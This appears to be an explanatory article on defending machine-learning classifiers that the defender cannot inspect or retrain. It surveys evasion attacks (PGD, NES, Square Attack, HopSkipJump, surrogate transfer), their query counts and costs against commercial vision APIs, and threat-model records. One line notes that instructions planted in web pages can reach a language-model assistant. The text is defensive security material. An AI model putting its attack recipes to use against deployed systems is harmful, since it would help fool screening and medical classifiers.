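# Defending machine-learning models you cannot inspect or change

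## Attacks, defences and who can see the model

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could get past linear filters by adding harmless words to their messages. In 2013 two groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently found a general method that also fools neural networks. A large research field has grown up since, and most of its defences assume that the defender owns the model and can read its weights (the numbers set by training), compute with them and retrain it.

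Many people who depend on a model cannot inspect or change it. A hospital may rent a diagnostic classifier through an API, an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer. Other models may run under encryption, in a sealed part of a processor, or on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The defenders of these models have to work from the outside, and their success depends heavily on what the attacker knows, which may be more than they do.

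The standard terms for attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use; in a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training; and in a privacy attack, the attacker tries to extract information about the model or its training data. Evasion does not require access to training, so anyone who can send an input to a finished model can attempt it.

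### Many small changes, one wrong answer

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and gives each possible class a score. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, and it measures how far the scores have to shift before the prediction changes.

An attacker adds a change d to an input x. The result, x + d, is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong even though d is small, meaning ‖d‖ ≤ ε for a limit ε that the tester fixes in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this definition. The reasoning is that a change this small does not alter the true class, so it should not alter the prediction.

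The two common ways of measuring d limit the attacker differently. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps on its brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect either limit, but they think a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attacks.

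*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a two-class classifier has the margin w·x + b and takes images of 100 by 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Each of the 10,000 weights in w is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the clean image has a margin of 1.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. The margin falls from 1.5 to −0.5, so the classifier picks the other class.

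Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 0.02, a hundredth as much, so the direction of the change matters. The number of pixels matters too. The largest fall an ℓ∞ attacker can cause is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n pixels with average absolute weight m, which grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. (The change in this example has an ℓ2 length of 1, so limits in different norms can't be compared as numbers.) Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A change of a quarter of the brightness scale is noticeable, but people could still read the digits.

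### Gradient attacks

A deep network has no single list of weights whose signs the attacker can copy. It does have a gradient, which tells the attacker how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A gradient attack goes like this:

1. Feed in the current image and compute the loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of L with respect to every pixel. This step uses the weights.
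3. Move each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeat.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label and Π pulls the result back within the allowed range. A single step of full size ε is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The repeated version is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

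The attack is more successful than the linear explanation of why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region where the network behaves linearly. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The example above therefore helps explain why small changes can add up, but it gives only a rough picture of what happens inside a deep network.

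### Adversarial training and why it needs the weights

The standard defence is to attack the model during its own training. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The inner part searches for the change d that most increases the model's loss on a given training image. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to keep the loss low even with that change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the correct labels and updates the weights on the altered images. The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a whole attack.

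Adversarial training gives partial protection. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 against the stronger PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at the 8/255 limit. The most robust of them gets 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is about 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary network of the same or similar design.

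Adversarial training requires reading the model's weights to compute gradients for the inner attack, and changing them in the outer update. A defender whose model is stored in a chip may be able to read the weights but not change them, and a customer who uses a model through an API can do neither.

### What the attacker sees and what the defender sees

The phrase "black box" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Applied to attackers, it describes what they know. In the strict sense, a white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through the whole system, including any defence, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The NIST taxonomy puts a range of "gray-box" attackers in between, such as one who knows the network's design but not its weights. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that papers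 use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, and suggested stating whether the attacker knows the task, the training algorithm and the architecture, whether the attacker can send test inputs, and whether the model returns probabilities or only a label.

A model's reported accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 46% against a white-box attacker and 64% against weaker attacks that did not use its weights.

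A defender's ability to see and change outputs, inputs, logs of past queries, training data and weights is separate from the attacker's. Goodfellow treats the situation as a game in which each side has its own set of possible moves, and the two sets need not match. The hospital with the rented classifier sees only outputs, but if the vendor built that classifier from a publicly available network, an attacker who guesses which one may hold something close to its weights. A phone maker can inspect all of its own model but cannot alter it once the phones have shipped, and anyone who buys a phone can try to extract the model.

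Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) formalised the defender's problem in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* The defender queries a model f and must use only pairs of inputs and outputs to find an operation R such that the new model R(f) resists adversarial attacks within a norm limit. Zhang and colleagues say an owner might keep f closed because published weights can leak private training data, or leave it unchanged because a field like medicine has too many models, already trained for different diseases, to retrain them all.

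The statement rules out adversarial training, which requires changing the model's weights. A defender can estimate the gradient that the inner attack needs by changing one pixel value at a time and observing the output, which takes roughly 3,072 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image, but queries cannot change the weights. The defender can therefore only put something around the model, such as a component D that cleans the input first, so that R(f)(x) = f(D(x)). Zhang and colleagues do this with a denoiser that they train through queries.

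The formulation limits the defender to queries, but not the attacker, who may know f and D completely. It also leaves f as fragile as before, so D offers no protection against an attacker who can reach f directly.

Vassilev and colleagues count three families of defence that have held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, both require access to the network's internals. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, because it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. This makes it the natural candidate for a defender who cannot inspect or change the model.

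### Attackers who know about the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The linear classifier from earlier shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose the defender cannot change the classifier, but rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before passing the image on. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the whole system is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack therefore fails, and a defender who stopped testing at this point would report perfect robustness.

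The adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. This gives the same attack as before, which moves each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. If the pixel values are spread evenly over the scale, one pixel in five is close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of those jumps by a full 0.05. The margin therefore falls by 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2, the same as with no defence.

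Researchers call this failure gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient without correcting the model's wrong answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, and this kind of substitution broke several of them. Robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Carlini and colleagues therefore see very little value in tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence, and warn that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough.

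### Are hidden weights a key?

The practice of assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands, so that only the key has to be secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defence algorithm secret, even when the model is a black box.

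Model weights are a poor equivalent of a cipher's secret key, which weakens the case for defending a closed model only against attackers who don't have them. Carlini and colleagues argue that a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Weights do badly on both conditions, unlike fresh random noise at each prediction, which meets them.

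New weights require a new training run, which a customer behind an API cannot order, and the old attack may still work afterwards. Changing a cipher's key makes knowledge of the old key useless, but Goodfellow (2018) shows two linear models, trained on different subsets of the same handwritten digits, that ended up with similar weights and hence similar adversarial examples. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) likens recovering a model's weights through queries to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages and studies their encryptions. Unlike network designers, cipher designers make resistance to this attack their primary objective. Network designers would struggle to do the same because a model's answers have to be informative for anyone to pay for them.

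Some defences use a secret key instead. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) makes the classifier and the defence algorithm public and keeps only the key secret, but does not address a white-box attacker who also has the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes keys inside the network, meant to stop an attack on one copy from working on another. A camera vendor could give each bank its own key, but a separate key for every mass-market unit that sells for a few dollars would be impractical, and those devices are the most exposed to physical tampering.

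Secrecy can still help. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a system can make its weaknesses harder to find, but object to secrecy as the main protection. Similarly, in *Obfuscated Gradients*, a defender may assume that the weights are hidden but should assume that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. It is sensible to treat hidden weights as a temporary advantage and to measure robustness both when the attacker has the weights and when they don't.

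A customer who can only query a model through an API cannot run a white-box test on it, because the test needs the same gradients as adversarial training and the customer cannot compute them. They can instead ask the model's owner to run the test, run it on a surrogate (an accessible model that stands in for the hidden one) and hope the result carries over, or look for a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows.

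## Recording what the defender and the attacker can each do

The options open to a customer depend on details that the terms "black box" and "white box" leave out, and "gray-box", the term for cases in between, is no clearer. NIST applies it even to an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses it for an attacker who knows the whole model but is unaware of the defence. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who knows at least which public network the model's makers started from. A defence that stops one of these attackers may not stop another.

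It is safer for the defender to list what each side can see, change and obtain before choosing a defence. The defender then compares the two lists item by item and rules out every defence that needs a capability the defender lacks.

### The defender's list

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) sorts defences into those that change the training, those that change the model's internal structure, and plug-ins that work from outside the model. A defender who cannot change the weights can use only the plug-ins. The last two rows of this table show which defences this rules out.

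| Defender's power | Defences it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| See labels | With control of inputs, a majority vote over noisy copies | Each answer takes many queries |
| See scores | Refusing inputs with a low top score; training a denoiser through queries | Some suppliers return few scores or none |
| Alter inputs | Denoising, other cleaning, added noise | Can spoil correct answers |
| Alter outputs | Hiding or distorting scores | Distorted scores do not affect label-only attacks |
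| Keep a query log | Spotting the run of similar queries that a search produces | Misses attacks that need no queries |
| Identify users | Query limits, closing accounts | One person may hold several accounts |
| Obtain training data or a similar model | Training a cleaner; testing on a surrogate | Results may not carry over to the real model |
| Ask the supplier for changes | Anything in the two rows below | The supplier has to agree |
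| Read inner layers or gradients (impossible through an ordinary API) | Checks on internal features; score changes that use gradients | Needs the weights, or a supplier who exposes the internals |
| Change weights or layers (impossible through an ordinary API) | Adversarial training, denoising layers, noise on the weights | Needs control of the model |

A defence described as "plug-in" may still require access to the model that a customer lacks. Liu and colleagues' DAFAR leaves the model unchanged, but it reconstructs each input from the features that the model's inner layers extract, and rejects the input if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. An owner who can read the inner layers but not rewrite them could use DAFAR, but an API customer could not, because they cannot read those layers.

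The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) has the same problem. It misleads attackers who rely on scores and works with many network designs, but it needs the Jacobian, a table of how each score responds to each pixel. The model's owner can compute this with about 15% more running time, but a customer would have to estimate it with thousands of queries per image.

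The simplest defence in Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues' *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (2019) returns a "null" label unless some class's score reaches a threshold, so any customer who receives scores can use it. Mahmood and colleagues found that it gave only limited security on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, even with a threshold of 0.99. Their stronger versions combine several networks, which the defender has to train.

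Randomized smoothing is harder to classify. Fu and colleagues count it as a change to the model's structure, but taking a vote over noisy copies of an image requires only the model's labels. However, ordinary models classify noisy images poorly, and the usual remedy is to retrain them.

### The attacker's list

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has to work with. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

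- Interactive queries: whether the attacker can try out inputs and adjust them before the real attempt. A malware author may have no way to test a file on the victim's scanner. Someone who runs an encrypted model in a secure enclave on their own computer can query it without limit.
- Detail of feedback: whether the attacker receives only the predicted label, the scores of the top k classes, or the scores of all classes.
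- Quality of auxiliary data: whether the attacker's own data have no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data behind the target model.
- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model.

They treat pretrained models as an extra entry, because an attacker who downloads a model trained on similar data gets much of the benefit of that data without having any of it.

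Recording only whether an attacker can query a model is too coarse for a defender who wants to set limits. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) uses a finer scale of none, one, a fixed number and unlimited. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 AI practitioners how many queries outsiders could send to their models. 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box evasion attacks in the study need. Those attacks still matter because they also work where the limit is higher, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

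The list also needs the attacker's aim and the largest change they may make to an input. *GuidedRay* (2026) fully specifies a label-only attacker, who sees only the model's top label. The attacker must change a given image by at most ε, using at most Q queries, so that the model assigns it to a chosen class t. They start with at least one image that the model already assigns to class t. Any such image is a form of auxiliary data and is easy to overlook.

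Suya and colleagues cover only attacks on finished models. A defender who did not train the model should also ask whether an outsider could have tampered with its training data, weights or source code. NIST lists all three kinds of tampering among attacker capabilities.

### Gaps and weak baselines in the attack literature

Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks into 24 combinations of access and data, and half of the combinations had no attacks. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. Only one attack was designed specifically for top-k scores, which they consider the most likely setting for a commercial API. For example, Clarifai, an image-recognition company, returns scores for at most 200 classes.

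An empty cell is not evidence of safety. Suya and colleagues took Square Attack, a random-search method that normally uses every score, and adapted it to a model that returns only the top class and its score. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat the existing top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. Attackers can always ignore a score, so having one cannot leave them worse off. The weak results therefore reflect immature attacks, and a defender whose API returns top-k scores should assume that attackers can succeed at least as often as the best label-only attack does.

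Later research comes closer to filling one of the gaps. The attacker in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) has some public models and as few as 1,000 images of an unrelated subject, such as faces when attacking a bird-species classifier.

Published query counts can also mislead, because some papers compare a new attack with a baseline that has less information. ODS-RGF, for example, uses four surrogate models to guide its queries. It needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates in a simple way. They first built adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which that failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. A defender who relied on the original comparison and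 capped users at 500 queries would have set the limit far too high.

The record should also include the attacker's computing time. Researchers usually stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10, or 40 when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Suya and colleagues let one such attack run for longer, and its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attack had fooled the surrogates almost at once, so an attacker or tester who stopped it then would have badly underestimated it.

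### When the attacker knows more than the defender

The model's origin needs the most careful comparison. An attacker who guesses which public network the supplier started from may gain a close stand-in for the hidden model, while a customer who doesn't know the origin can't even use that network for testing. Many models are built from existing ones, and 48.1% of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tune models from third parties.

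Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public networks, called backbones, and attacked them with varying amounts of information. Their "backbone attack" does not use the labels or the classifier's final layers. It uses PGD to find a change d to the image x that moves the backbone's internal description, B(x + d), as far as possible from the original, B(x), by maximising 1 − cos(B(x), B(x + d)). These images fooled the tuned classifiers almost as often as a white-box attack did. On average, having the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing every detail of the tuning without having any weights.

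Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box attack, but how close it came to white-box results is a better reason for concern. The black-box attack was Square Attack with only 10 queries per image, and Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries in Suya and colleagues' experiment.

The risk extends beyond photographs. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) uses public encoders for EEG recordings of brain activity to attack private classifiers built on them, without querying those classifiers. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who has the public encoder but no access to the tasks others use it for, and who wants to cause a particular wrong answer. Many private systems can be built on one public encoder, so an attack on it may threaten all of them.

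*TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes defending speech-recognition models by computing adversarial examples on the public base model and including them when fine-tuning the private one. In its experiments, this worked much better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning against attacks built on the base model. Only someone who can train the model can do this, but a customer can ask the supplier to do it.

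Suppliers may not be able to keep a model's origin secret for long. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found the base model's name within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy on their own computer. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin and said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That much further training may make Kimi a poor surrogate for Composer 2. Even so, a defender who had listed the base model as unknown to attackers would have had to correct the entry the same day.

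### Four sample records

The entries below are examples, and a real record would draw on the contract, the documentation and some test queries. If an answer is unknown, the cautious choice is to assume that the attacker has the access and the defender does not.

| Deployment | Defender can | Defender lacks | Attacker can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop that screens sellers' photos through a vision API | See top-k scores, clean photos, hide scores, log sellers | Weights, training data, the vendor's logs | See whether the shop accepts a photo; open an account with the vendor |
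| Hospital with a sealed diagnostic device | See the diagnosis, restrict who uses the device, perhaps check scans first | Inner layers, any change the maker will not make | Perhaps alter one scan; use public images and encoders |
| Phone app with a built-in model | Add code around the model, issue updates | Control of the phone, a reliable query log | Query without limit, remove the added code, try to extract the weights |
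| Firm with an assistant built on a language-model API | Add instructions, filter text in both directions, log and identify users | Weights, training data | Read whole replies, rephrase and retry, query the provider directly |

The shop's log and hidden scores protect it less than they seem to, because a seller can open an account with the same vendor, use the full top-k scores there to develop an adversarial photo, and send the shop only the finished version. Cleaning the photos is more promising because the attack must then survive a step that the vendor's API does not include. The seller may guess that step, so the shop should test its defence against a seller who has.

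The attacker's lack of queries is only partly reassuring for the hospital. Suya and colleagues use a medical classifier as their example of a target for an attacker with plenty of unrelated data, such as ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. That case is one of the empty cells in their grid, so the hospital cannot look up a success rate. It can ask the maker which public encoder, if any, the device uses. If the maker names one, the hospital could run the attack on that encoder itself and check whether the altered scans fool the device.

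The app's maker has a harder problem because attackers can develop attacks on their own phones and then use them on other people's. Query limits and distorted scores do little when the attacker can remove the code that applies them. Unless an enclave or similar hardware protects the weights, the maker should plan for a white-box attacker. Even with an enclave, the attacker can send as many queries as they like.

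The taxonomy fits the language-model firm least well because Suya and colleagues designed it for image classifiers. A written reply gives an attacker more information than a label but no scores, and there is no agreed ε for separating small changes to a request from large ones. The firm also has to list every source of text that reaches the model, because someone who never uses the assistant may be able to plant instructions in a web page or document that the assistant reads.

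## Estimating what an attacker can do without the weights

After using the finished record to identify which attacks are possible against a deployment, the defender needs a rough estimate of how often each would succeed and what it would cost the attacker. Hiding the weights of an ordinary image classifier (one without adversarial training) often adds only a few cents to that cost. It protects a robust model better, but how much better depends on how many queries the attacker can send and how much they can change the input.

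### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, just as a defender can, but this is slow on large images. Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so a single gradient would need more than 268,000 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change every pixel at once, using a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES):

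1. Draw a random direction u, with one random number for each pixel value.
2. Query the model on x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small, and note the probability P of the class the attacker wants.
3. Do this for n random directions and combine the answers: g = (1/2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.
4. Take one PGD step, using the sign of g in place of the true gradient's, and start again.

When σ is small, the difference in brackets is roughly 2σ times the slope of P along uᵢ. Directions in which P rises steeply therefore get a large positive weight, those in which it falls get a negative weight, and the weighted sum of the directions leans towards the true gradient.

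The estimated gradient g points only slightly toward the true gradient. With 50 directions on an Inception-sized image, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.014, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The attack still works because the errors differ from round to round and partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up. It takes thousands of queries because it needs many rounds for this to happen.

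Ilyas and colleagues tried to make Inception v3 give a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, with ε = 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top class and that class's score, the median rose to 49,624. When it returned only labels, the median was 2.7 million, and the attack still succeeded on 90% of images. They also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only some of its classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the one example they published took about 20,000 queries.

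### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradient. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour, and queries the model. The attacker keeps the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the others, and otherwise discards it. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller.

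Squares work well because most image networks start with small square filters that slide across the picture. A square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other arrangement of the same number of pixels. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with scattered pixels.

The attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image tested at ε = 0.05, with a median of 11 queries. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough. These counts are far lower than those for NES, partly because the goal is easier when any wrong answer counts as a success.

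Gradient masking does not stop Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On one digit classifier, PGD with 100 random restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. PGD greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness, even though it is a white-box attack. Customers who receive scores can run Square Attack themselves, so they can test a model usefully without computing gradients.

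### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from most small changes, because the label stays the same. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), the attacker therefore works at the decision boundary, where a tiny change is enough to flip the label. They start from an image that the model already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original, and bring it closer in rounds:

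1. Search along the straight line between the wrong image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point x next to the boundary.
2. Query B random points at a small distance δ around x. Let φ be +1 where the model is still wrong and −1 where it is right, and compute (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b. This average points roughly away from the correct class.
3. Step in that direction, then return to the first step. The next search usually ends closer to the original.

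The attacker chooses the number of rounds, and more rounds give a smaller change. *PopSkipJump* (2021) lists the standard settings, which determine the number of queries. Each line search stops when the interval is d^(−3/2) of the distance to the original, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, each search takes about 26 queries. The number of random points grows with the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, then 25 rounds take about 8,600 random points and 650 search queries.

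That total fits the rule of thumb in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. A supplier who stops returning scores may therefore force an attacker to make about a hundred times as many queries, which matters if the supplier also limits queries.

### Using a surrogate

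In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack such as PGD on a surrogate model and sends the finished image to the target. The attack works to the extent that the same change raises the loss of both models. The main risk is overfitting, where the change exploits a quirk of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. A common remedy is to resize the image randomly at each step. Another is to add momentum, which averages out the quirks by keeping part of the previous direction: gₜ = μgₜ₋₁ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, where μ sets how much to keep.

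*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in 14,950 evaluations. The best pair of transfer methods fooled 17 ImageNet models 78.5% of the time on average, although five of the 17 were also the surrogates. Most methods stopped improving after about 50 steps, and those with momentum got worse after 10 unless the attacker adjusted them, so extra computing time does not always help as much as it did in Suya and colleagues' experiment.

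The best score-based attack and the best label-only attack in *BlackboxBench* both combine queries with a surrogate. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a similar attack, BASES, which builds an adversarial image against many surrogates at once and uses the target's answers to adjust how much each surrogate counts. With 20 surrogates and a perturbation limit of 12/255, it fooled Google Cloud Vision on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. The attackers knew nothing about Google's model and little about its labels. But their test was lenient because it counted any change of the top label as a success, even if the new label also described the picture correctly.

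### What the queries cost

Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 in 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues. The table uses that price for every attack, and a defender can scale the last column to their own supplier's price.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | Nothing beforehand | Any wrong answer | 1 | 0.24 cents |
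| BASES on Google Cloud Vision | Top labels and scores | Any other top label | 2.9 (average) | 0.7 cents |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50 | All scores | Any wrong answer | 73 (average) | 18 cents |
| HopSkipJump, 25 rounds | Label | Any wrong answer | About 9,200 | $22 |
| NES on Inception v3 | All scores | Chosen answer | 11,550 (median) | $28 |
| NES on Inception v3 | Top class and its score | Chosen answer | 49,624 (median) | $119 |
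| NES on Inception v3 | Label | Chosen answer | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 |

Only the last row would deter an attacker with much to gain, and label-only attacks have since become more efficient. Rate limits are not a serious obstacle either. Chen and colleagues report that Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours.

These figures are typical, but individual images vary widely. Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every query attack failed or used most of the query limit, mainly because the images lay far from the model's decision boundary. A seller who wants to get a banned product past the online shop's filter can take twenty photos and use whichever is easiest to alter. Someone tampering with one patient's scan has no such choice, so the average is a better guide for the hospital than for the shop.

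### Robust models are much harder to attack

Most of these counts come from ordinary models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether the attacks also work on models with adversarial training. It ran 13 of them on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks. Two, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, used only queries, with at most 1,000 per image. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combined queries with surrogate models.

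Against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA and LGV, the best transfer attack, each succeeded about 90% of the time, and BASES succeeded 81% of the time. Against a ResNet-50 with simple adversarial training, all 13 attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time. TREMBA fell to 3.6% and BASES to 2.8%. Quadrupling the effort behind these two attacks barely helped, and TREMBA rose only to 5.2%.

Djilani and colleagues then tested nine robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. These are the success rates for three of them, next to those of AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks:

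| Robust model | Best transfer attack | Best of BASES and TREMBA | Square Attack | AutoAttack, with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| Swin-L | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much hiding the weights helps. Without the weights, the attacker succeeds about a third to two fifths as often as with them. Hiding the weights helps most when the model is already robust. It achieves little on an ordinary model, where white-box attacks almost always succeed and the best black-box attacks succeed about 90% of the time.

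The ranking of defences also changes with the attacker's access. The second-best model on the leaderboard combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It did well against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with only simple adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness, since attackers usually build their images on ordinary surrogate models.

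### Matching the surrogate to the target

The transfer attacks in the table above all used ordinary surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates, success rates against robust targets rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, and GHOST, another transfer attack, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35 points on average, and BASES fell from 81% to 18%.

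In measurements on 1,000 images, the gradients of robust models resembled each other more than they resembled those of ordinary models, even when the designs differed. Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks transfer best between models with the same kind of training, and they link this to how fine a level of image detail each kind of model relies on.

An attacker who does not know whether the target is robust can try one image from each kind of surrogate. A defender should do the same and record the higher success rate. Going by the BASES figures, testing a robust model only with ordinary surrogates could underestimate the danger tenfold.

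### How far to trust the low success rates

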